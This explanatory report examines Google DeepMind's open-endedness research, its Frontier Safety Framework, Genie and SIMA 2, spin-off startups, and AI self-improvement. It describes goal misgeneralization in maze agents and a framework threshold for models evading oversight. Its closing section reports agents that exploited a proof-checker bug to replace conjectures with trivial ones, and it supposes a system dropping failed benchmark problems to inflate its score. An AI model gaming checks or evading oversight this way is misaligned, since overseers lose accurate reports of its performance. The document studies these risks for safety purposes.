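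The method can be adapted to other settings by replacing its three components. Researchers can also look for failures safely in generated worlds, as the Gemini Robotics Team showed with the robot that touched a person's hand.

### Mazes that reveal a wrong goal

Rainbow Teaming looks for bad answers. A wrong goal is harder to find, because an agent pursuing one may behave perfectly throughout training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether choosing training levels by regret could reveal such a goal. One of the researchers was Michael Dennis, who introduced the regret-based method PAIRED and co-wrote the 2024 paper on open-endedness.

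Their main example is a mouse that should learn to find cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner scores almost as well as one that learns to go to the cheese. In the table, a mouse gets 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the corner-seeking mouse is assumed never to find it anywhere else.

| Training mazes with the cheese elsewhere | Corner-seeker's average score | Its regret on those mazes |
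|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.001% | 0.99999 | 1 |

Ordinary training raises the average score but always stops slightly short of perfection. If it stops at 0.99, the mouse may still be seeking the corner rather than the cheese. An adversary that picks mazes by regret concentrates on the rare ones where the mouse does far worse than it could, so the mouse keeps failing until it learns to look for the cheese.

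Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both halves of this argument. Let α be the share of training levels that reveal the difference between the two goals, and let ε be how far below the best possible score training may stop. Scores run from 0 to 1.

- When training maximises the average score and α ≤ ε, some policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal counts as successfully trained. Suppose that a share β of the levels in use after training are revealing, and that the wrong goal can cost more than C on each. The policy's average score can then fall more than βC short of the best possible.
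- When training minimises the worst-case regret to within ε, the policy falls at most ε short of the best possible score on any mix of levels.

For example, with α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8, average-case training permits a loss of more than 0.8 after training, while regret-based training permits at most 0.02. The average-case result shows only that an agent could learn the wrong goal; it might still learn the right one. The regret-based result requires an adversary that can find the worst levels, and real adversaries often can't.

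The experiments used three small grid worlds, each with a wrong goal that fits most of the training mazes:

| World | Right goal | Wrong goal | Revealing mazes needed with random training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

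In the third environment, each key opens one chest. Most training mazes have three keys and ten chests, so it makes sense to pick up every key. The mazes that reveal what the agent has learned to pursue have ten keys and three chests. In these, an agent that has learned to pursue keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it needs.

The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried using no revealing mazes and only revealing mazes. They compared random training with two regret-based methods. One was a form of level replay, which returns to stored mazes with high regret. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored mazes. They then tested the agents on 256 revealing mazes.

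In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based version learned the right goal when 1 per cent of the mazes were revealing, while random training failed at that share. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three worlds, even with 1 revealing maze in 100,000. But computing exact regret required a program that solved each maze perfectly, and no such program exists for most real tasks.

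The practical alternative estimates the best possible score on a maze from the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random training. Agents seldom score well by chance in mazes with few chests, so these revealing mazes appeared to have little regret and the adversary seldom chose them. The better search method worsened the problem because it could follow the misleading estimate more closely.

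Level replay also can't help if the revealing mazes never appear. ACCEL can still help if its edits can create them, for example by moving the cheese, but in the main experiments the edits never turned an ordinary maze into a revealing one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the revealing mazes. A program can easily check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but SIMA 2 practised in Genie's worlds with a Gemini model as judge. If an adversary generated a street that exposed the delivery robot's preference for bright signs, and the brightest sign also misled the judge, the judge would record a success and the street would appear to have no regret.

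The researchers expect the approach to improve as AI does, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare, revealing situations. In mazes, the more advanced methods were generally more robust, which supports this expectation. But nobody can compute the best possible score for a Genie world, so developers would have to rely on estimates like the one that failed in Keys and Chests.

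### What Google DeepMind has committed to

Google DeepMind set out its general safety strategy in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper concentrates on people who misuse a model and on models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It proposes two defences against unintended aims. Better training and oversight should produce a model with the right aims, and monitoring and restricted access should limit the damage if they don't. Both defences could apply to an agent that sets its own tasks, though they aren't specific to such agents.

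The company's more concrete commitments are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the newest of the four versions listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. It is built around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The new version adds tracked capability levels for less severe but still significant risks. Three levels matter most for AI that improves itself:

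| Level | Threshold | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | The model knows enough about its situation, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that DeepMind can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | Judged case by case |
| AI research acceleration, level 1 (critical) | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
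| AI research automation, level 1 (critical) | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | Level 4 |

The security levels, from a scale by the research organisation RAND, concern the theft or alteration of a model's weights. Google DeepMind recommends the higher level for full automation because someone with the stolen model and enough computing power might quickly build much more powerful systems. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt this level.

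The acceleration threshold describes something that has already happened, so it would come too late as the only warning. The framework therefore includes alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. DeepMind may also use the pace of its own research as evidence, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Criminals, by contrast, might work harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model. To use its research pace as evidence, DeepMind would have to separate the model's contribution from that of more staff and computing power.

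Once a model reaches one of the two research levels, DeepMind has to assess the remaining risk and support its conclusion with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. It has to do this before deploying the model externally and before any high-risk deployment inside the company.

None of the capability levels or assessment steps mentions agents that choose their own training tasks. This is partly sensible, because a dangerous ability is dangerous however a model acquired it. A self-rewriting coding agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine would reach the research thresholds if it became good enough, whether people or the agent had chosen its exercises. But assessors could miss an ability that fits none of the listed risks, and an agent that chooses its own tasks may well develop one.

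Timing is a bigger difficulty, because DeepMind checks versions of a model for material changes in capability when a post-training run is complete, and an open-ended curriculum is meant to go on indefinitely. Someone would have to decide when to stop and test. The framework allows for this by providing for risk management throughout development "as appropriate", but it sets no testing interval for an agent that is still learning.

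Even at the critical research levels, the framework also doesn't require safeguards on a model's use, such as monitoring, when the model is only being developed further. That is reasonable for a model that only learns from stored text, but an agent that learns by acting can do harm during training if its actions have real effects. For example, an office agent that practises on the company's real files could delete them. DeepMind might count such practice as high-risk internal deployment, in which case the safeguards would apply.

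The company makes most of these decisions. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and the stricter security against misuse, but criticises the limited external accountability and the thin governance section, which is a single paragraph about internal responsibilities. DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it makes that assessment itself.

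### Precautions for Genie and SIMA 2

DeepMind has disclosed less about the safety of its generated worlds and the agents that train in them. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced Genie 3, they acknowledged that its open-ended, real-time abilities raised new safety challenges, and worked with an internal team for responsible development. The company limited the first release partly to learn about the risks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Subscribers got access almost six months later.

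Genie 4 followed the same pattern much faster, and its first subscribers got access about three weeks after the announcement. Hadsell and colleagues report that internal evaluations before the launch aimed to prevent harmful or malicious content, and that trusted testers got the model first. All its video and sound carry SynthID, an imperceptible watermark that helps identify AI-generated material.

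These precautions protect people who use Genie or see its videos, but they don't address what an agent might learn in the worlds Genie generates. A robot trained on a simulated street with no harmful content can still learn the wrong goal.

DeepMind also publishes model cards, short documents on how it designed and evaluated a model. In late November 2026, the index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* included Gemini Omni, the video generator Veo 3 and several robotics models, but not Genie or SIMA. Genie 4 draws on Gemini models that do have cards, and SIMA 2 is also built on a Gemini model. But a card for the original model is a poor guide to an agent that has been trained further. SIMA 2, for example, scores lower in science and mathematics than the Gemini model it was built on.

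SIMA 2's limited release reduces the harm it could do, and it acts only in games and generated worlds. A published test of how its behaviour changed during self-improvement would therefore matter less for protecting today's users than for preparing for robots. The SIMA Team hopes the agent's skills will eventually transfer to the physical world. If they do, the same training loop would produce agents that can cause physical damage.

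### Failures without a second attempt

Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee every problem in an open-ended system. They argue that if some failures are inevitable and unpredictable, people and AI systems have to work together to solve them as they arise. They want safety to be "anti-fragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that get stronger when damaged. This means monitoring the system, understanding new risks and coordinating a rapid response.

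They see open-ended discovery as part of the answer, because managing a superintelligence will take solutions that nobody has thought of yet. They compare this to the way human societies have developed norms and institutions over generations to govern increasingly capable people. They also warn that a system that stopped making discoveries would lose its ability to respond to new dangers.

Trial and error works only if someone is left to learn from the failures. Societies could improve their institutions this way because they survived their errors. Suppose developers have to go through 20 serious failures before an open-ended system is safe enough, and each failure has an independent 1 per cent chance of being irreversible. The chance of at least one irreversible failure is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the chance per failure is 5 per cent, it rises to about 64 per cent. Learning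 quickly reduces the number of failures, but not the chance that any given failure is irreversible.

Google DeepMind's framework combines adaptive safety, in Hughes and colleagues' sense, with safeguards set in advance. It leaves some safeguards undecided until a model reaches the relevant level, because the company can't always anticipate which will be appropriate. But it recommends setting up strong protection in advance for the weights of advanced research models, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. The company warns that the theft of a model capable of automating AI research could be catastrophic.

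Rainbow Teaming and the maze experiments suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. Both let developers fail many times where failure does little harm, then repair the system before it acts anywhere else. This is the strongest argument for using open-ended search in safety work. It answers part of the objection, because developers can always try again after a failure in simulation. But this only helps with failures that the simulation can produce and the judge can detect.

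Adapting as failures arise is therefore reasonable for an agent whose mistakes are visible and reversible, such as SIMA 2 in a game, but not for one that can copy itself, release a dangerous design or operate heavy machinery near people. Developers may not know in advance when an open-ended system will move from the first group to the second, so they need to limit its access before they discover its capabilities.

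## How was the agenda received, and is it still Google DeepMind's?

Eight researchers argued that superhuman AI must be open-ended, but this was not Google DeepMind policy. The company uses many of the methods they recommended, though at least two of the eight have left. Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that Tim Rocktäschel and Jeff Clune co-founded, is now making the most direct attempt to act on the claim. Its investors include Google's venture capital arm.

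### Eight authors and one company

Hughes and colleagues called their 2024 work a position paper, the conference term for a paper that argues for a view and doesn't have to report new experiments. They presented the argument as their own.

DeepMind's official statements make a weaker claim, and they concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than superintelligence. The company called world models a key stepping stone to AGI when it announced Genie 3 in 2025, and Google used the same phrase for Genie 4 in October 2026. The phrase implies that world models help, but there may be other ways to reach AGI. AGI is also a lower bar than superintelligence, since it usually means roughly human ability across many tasks. And a world model can be useful without an open-ended system around it, as Waymo's simulator is.

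In open-endedness research, "stepping stone" has a second meaning. Lehman and Stanley use it for something that often looks nothing like the goal and is therefore hard to recognise in advance. A company that announces a stepping stone is using the term in its ordinary sense, for a stage on a route it believes it already knows.

A better guide to opinion inside the company is *From AGI to ASI*, because it covers the same transition as the 2024 paper. Its fourteen authors include Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways to superintelligence, which could run in parallel:

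- more computing power, larger models and more data
- new algorithms that extend or replace today's approach
- large groups of AI agents that are superintelligent together
- recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI

Open-endedness isn't one of the four. The reference list includes Genie, AdA and POET but not the 2024 paper.

Genewein and colleagues do not reject the agenda. They call AdA a very successful example of getting training data from simulation, and they leave open whether scaling up open-ended search and self-improvement would be enough to reach ASI. But they also take seriously a route that Hughes and colleagues discounted, in which developers run millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI, each far faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this wouldn't be a step from AGI to ASI, even though no single copy would be smarter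 than a human. Hughes and colleagues could answer that such a population would do research and so be open-ended as a whole, but it would still have become open-ended through scale.

### Reception among researchers

Hughes and colleagues presented the paper in Vienna on 25 July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. They gave a fifteen-minute talk in a session on agents and world modelling. Most accepted papers get only a poster, so the organisers evidently thought this one deserved attention. Genie also won a best paper award there, for a working model. Neither the talk nor the award shows that the reviewers agreed that ASI must be open-ended.

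Rocktäschel made the case at another large conference, ICLR, as an invited speaker in 2025. According to the published abstract, pursuing ASI "requires a shift" from narrow objectives towards open-endedness. The practical results it lists are automated prompt engineering, automated red teaming and debates between AI systems. These techniques are useful, but they improve existing language models and are weak evidence about what superintelligence requires.

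The paper was also assigned reading in a computer vision seminar at the University of Freiburg in the winter of 2024–25. Students were asked to explain the definition, say what foundation models lack, and show how one of the four routes could make a model open-ended, but not to assess whether the central claim was true.

Later papers have also focused more on the definition of open-endedness than on the claim about ASI. Zhu and Van Roy proposed a replacement definition, while Sheth, Wehner and colleagues based their safety warning on the original. Their paper first circulated as *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, which closely echoes the title of the 2024 paper. They differ from that paper mainly on timing, arguing that safety should be addressed before deployment.

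Some safety researchers have used the methods instead of criticising the agenda, as in the maze experiments on wrong goals.

### An awkward fit with the "myth of the objective"

Kenneth Stanley's work is one of the main sources of the agenda but also raises a difficulty for it. According to Big Think's *Kenneth O. Stanley*, he co-wrote *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned: The Myth of the Objective* and led an open-endedness team at OpenAI, so DeepMind was not the only large laboratory with a team on the subject.

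ASI is itself an extremely ambitious objective. If aiming directly at ambitious goals tends to hide the steps that lead to them, a plan to reach ASI by open-ended search may undermine itself. The problem appears in Rocktäschel's abstract, which recommends giving up narrow objectives to reach a very large one.

Clune's 2019 proposal can avoid this problem because the designer uses the goal to choose the process, but not to decide which candidates survive. This works only if the designer is patient. A laboratory that has to show progress every few months will probably start selecting candidates by benchmark score, which brings back the problem seen in the deceptive maze.

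### Doubts about superintelligence

Some scepticism concerns ASI itself. Genewein and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology". On this view, AI's effects could be profound, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

This doesn't refute the 2024 claim that if someone builds an ASI, it will be open-ended. That could be true even if nobody ever builds one. But it would then matter much less, and the reasons to study open-ended systems would have to come from their use in games, robotics or science.

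Alexander Lerchner, another of the fourteen people who wrote *From AGI to ASI*, raises a different doubt, which the paper calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because discovering them requires an agent with experience to connect symbols to physical reality. The paper illustrates the barrier with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only science from before Newton. This model seems highly unlikely to derive general relativity without the concepts of calculus, gravitation or electromagnetism.

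The example resembles Silver and Sutton's, and supports the view of Hughes and colleagues that a fixed collection of human data isn't enough. But if Lerchner is right, the remedy Hughes and colleagues propose may be too weak, because a new physical concept has to be tested against the physical world, and a model such as Genie can only reproduce what it learned from video. Discovery would proceed at the speed of chemical reactions and laboratory work, however fast the computers were. Genewein and colleagues treat this barrier as a hypothesis, and think large groups of agents might still become superintelligent even if it held.

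### Recursive Superintelligence

Recursive Superintelligence announced itself on 13 May 2026. It had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). The investment firms GV and Greycroft led the round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. The company had fewer than 30 staff in London and San Francisco. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce.

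Rocktäschel explains Recursive's purpose with the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge eventually grows too fast for people to keep up with it or fit it together. The Decoder reports that the company wants to get past this barrier by automating the whole scientific method, beginning with AI research. In 2024, Rocktäschel and his co-authors wanted people to remain able to learn from what an open-ended system discovers. If people already can't keep up with human science, learning from an automated scientist will be even harder.

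In *Recursive Superintelligence*, the investor GV describes a system that finds its own limitations, writes its own benchmarks and rewrites its own code. The first target is the capability of "50,000 PhDs", applied to AI research. Later uses would include medicines, batteries and fusion energy. GV also says that four employees co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune.

GV's description stays close to the 2024 argument. Hughes and colleagues called foundation models and open-endedness "orthogonal dimensions" that are particularly powerful together. GV writes that pretraining has unlocked great abilities but that the industry also needs "orthogonal S-curves", meaning separate technologies that each improve quickly for a time and then level off.

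Under the plan, the system would write its own benchmarks, whereas people set the benchmark in the published experiments. Such a system can make its benchmarks harder as it improves, but it can also make them easier. If an agent solves 60 of 100 problems and then drops 30 of the 40 it failed, its score rises from 60 to 86 per cent even though the agent has not improved.

GV mentions the founders' commitment to safety and their work on Rainbow Teaming but doesn't explain how the system would avoid this problem. An investor's announcement is also written to present the company well, so this one is not evidence that the method works, though it is good evidence of what the founders intend.

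### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's departure is also relevant, although he was not one of the eight authors. DeepMind told its staff in January 2026 that he was leaving, and he founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, cites a person familiar with Silver's thinking who said he wanted to return to the "awe and wonder" of AI's hardest problems. He aims to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

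Silver gives human knowledge a much smaller role than Rocktäschel and his co-authors did, although "endlessly learning" sounds like open-endedness. Kahn illustrates the reasoning with AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. In the second game, the expert commentators took one of AlphaGo's moves for a mistake, but it later proved important to the win. If human judges had scored each move during training, they might have taught the program not to play that move.

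According to Kahn, reinforcement learning purists would therefore rather discard human knowledge and have AI systems learn from first principles. That might lead to stranger discoveries, but people might understand fewer of them.

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that four of the six people who joined in September came from DeepMind. One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, co-wrote the 2021 XLand paper. Another, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, a small version of what Clune called learning the learning rule.

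| | Recursive Superintelligence | Ineffable Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| People from this research | Rocktäschel, Clune | Silver, Czarnecki, Oh |
| Money raised | $650 million | $1.1 billion |
| Valuation | $4.65 billion | $5 billion |
| Main method | AI that rewrites and tests its own code | Reinforcement learning from experience |
| Role of human knowledge | Builds on pretrained models | As small as possible |
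| Link with Google | Investment from GV | Computing from Google Cloud |

Google no longer directs the research, but it has a financial interest in the success of both Recursive and Ineffable. Its venture arm co-led Recursive's funding round, and Ineffable agreed to a computing partnership with Google Cloud in July.

### Who stayed, and who is in charge

Rocktäschel and Hughes have left, but Jack Parker-Holder, another author, co-led Genie 3, one of the company's most visible projects, in 2025. The Open-Endedness Team also continues under Roberta Raileanu. Her co-authors on the October 2026 Minecraft run included Faldor, first author on OMNI-EPIC, which Clune co-wrote. People have therefore moved in more than one direction between the academic groups, the startups and DeepMind.

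On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, replaced him and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan (2026) reported the same change in Fortune, and Pichai and Hassabis announced it to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

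*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said he had increasingly passed the daily running of Gemini to Kavukcuoglu before the change and had not been forced out. Axios reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, which some staff blamed partly on low morale, and that several leading researchers had gone to competitors. On the same day as the change, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and three colleagues left to found Discovery Loop, another company in which Google will invest.

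Kavukcuoglu told staff that his main focus was the clearest possible path to delivering the Gemini roadmap, and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Those priorities make it hard to pursue research whose founders warn against setting a goal in advance, but they don't show that DeepMind abandoned the work. The company released Genie 4 less than three months later, and the Minecraft run came from the Open-Endedness Team. Both also serve the roadmap, since Genie 4 depends on Gemini models and the Minecraft agents demonstrated Gemini 4 Argon.

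### Is Gemini improving itself?

By late 2026, Google's executives were talking much more about recursive self-improvement than about open-endedness. The two ideas overlap, but a system could keep improving its own training code without producing anything people find new or can learn from, and an open-ended system could keep inventing games without getting better at AI research.

DeepMind was cautious at first. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

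AI was nevertheless writing over 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety report, as cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with around 75 per cent AI involvement rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

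AI can write most of the code without speeding up research very much. If programming takes up a share f of the work and AI makes that part s times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If programming were 30 per cent of the work and AI made it five times as fast, research as a whole would go only about 1.3 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the figure would be about 1.4, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. These figures are invented, but a gain of that size could be hard to see in an index that varies from model to model.

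A month later, Kavukcuoglu was more positive. In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He also promised to keep human oversight of the process. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

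Both statements can be true. The October report was about how fast capability was rising, while Kavukcuoglu was also talking about how often the company releases models. A lab that debugs and tunes its models faster can release more versions without its best model improving any faster. His remark also covered models released after the report.

The consequences of each statement may also have influenced it. A substantial speed-up would bring a model to a critical level in DeepMind's safety framework, so by finding no significant speed-up, the company avoids having to make a safety case. Investors, by contrast, want to hear about acceleration. Alphabet planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called self-improvement "a key component of the AI investment thesis" and admitted that current revenue could not justify the spending,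 according to The Next Web.

The October figures are better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's remark because only the figures include a measured trend. But if self-improvement is a major factor, the next version of that index should show it.

Interest in self-improvement extends beyond DeepMind's managers. In a memo first reported by The Information and quoted by Turing Post, Google co-founder Sergey Brin gives the final aim as "AI takeoff, or AI that can improve itself" and calls for models to become the main developers. These goals are much closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine than to Genie.

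### Open-ended methods inside the loop

According to Faisal, self-improvement at Google means that AI systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. None of these tasks requires an open-ended method, because people choose the aim and the AI helps them reach it. Generating training data comes closest, since a system could invent tasks at the edge of a model's ability, but Faisal doesn't say that Google's does.

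*From AGI to ASI* makes the connection more explicit by including automatic curricula like POET's and learned world models like Genie among its examples of limited recursive improvement that are arguably already under way. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways for AI to improve itself and compare each with a process in human history. The last column of the table below adds the closest system from open-endedness research.

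| Type of self-improvement | What gets better | Human counterpart | Closest open-ended system (own comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Code, algorithms and chip designs | Biological evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Memetic | Reusable data, such as tools, proofs and notes | Culture | SIMA 2's bank of experience |
| Cooperative | Division of labour, with the savings reinvested | Specialisation | None of the systems built so far |

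The four Minecraft agents divided their work, but they didn't reinvest what they saved in further specialisation, so they don't fill the last row.

AlphaEvolve is the clearest industrial use of the kind of evolutionary search that Hughes and colleagues recommended. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks, and has improved circuits in production chips. It can also make later models cheaper to train. But people choose each problem it works on, so its results are evidence for the search technique and not for letting a system set its own problems.

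Less visibly, the industry has also moved toward task generation, one of the four routes Hughes and colleagues listed. Genewein and colleagues report that, over the past year, the later stages of training have begun to match or overtake pretraining in computing power. Those stages often use synthetic reinforcement learning tasks, which developers create instead of collecting from human work. These tasks may adapt to the model, as they did in POET and XLand, or they may form a very large fixed set.

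Progress by this route depends on telling good results from bad ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and think self-improvement might stall or degenerate if tests can't keep pace with the systems they measure. They suggest creating benchmarks automatically, for example by having one model set problems and another solve them. They also suggest using open-ended goals such as general scientific progress, although feedback would then be slow and sparse.

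They describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) that shows how such a loop can go wrong. Agents at a simulated conference had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures, with a program checking the proofs. When the problems became difficult, one agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on problems they hadn't solved.

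Several agents objected without being told to. They pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the cheating could have been contained if these agents had been able to penalise the cheats or reach the experimenters. Genewein and colleagues add that developers would first have to make sure the objecting agents could not be persuaded to cheat too.
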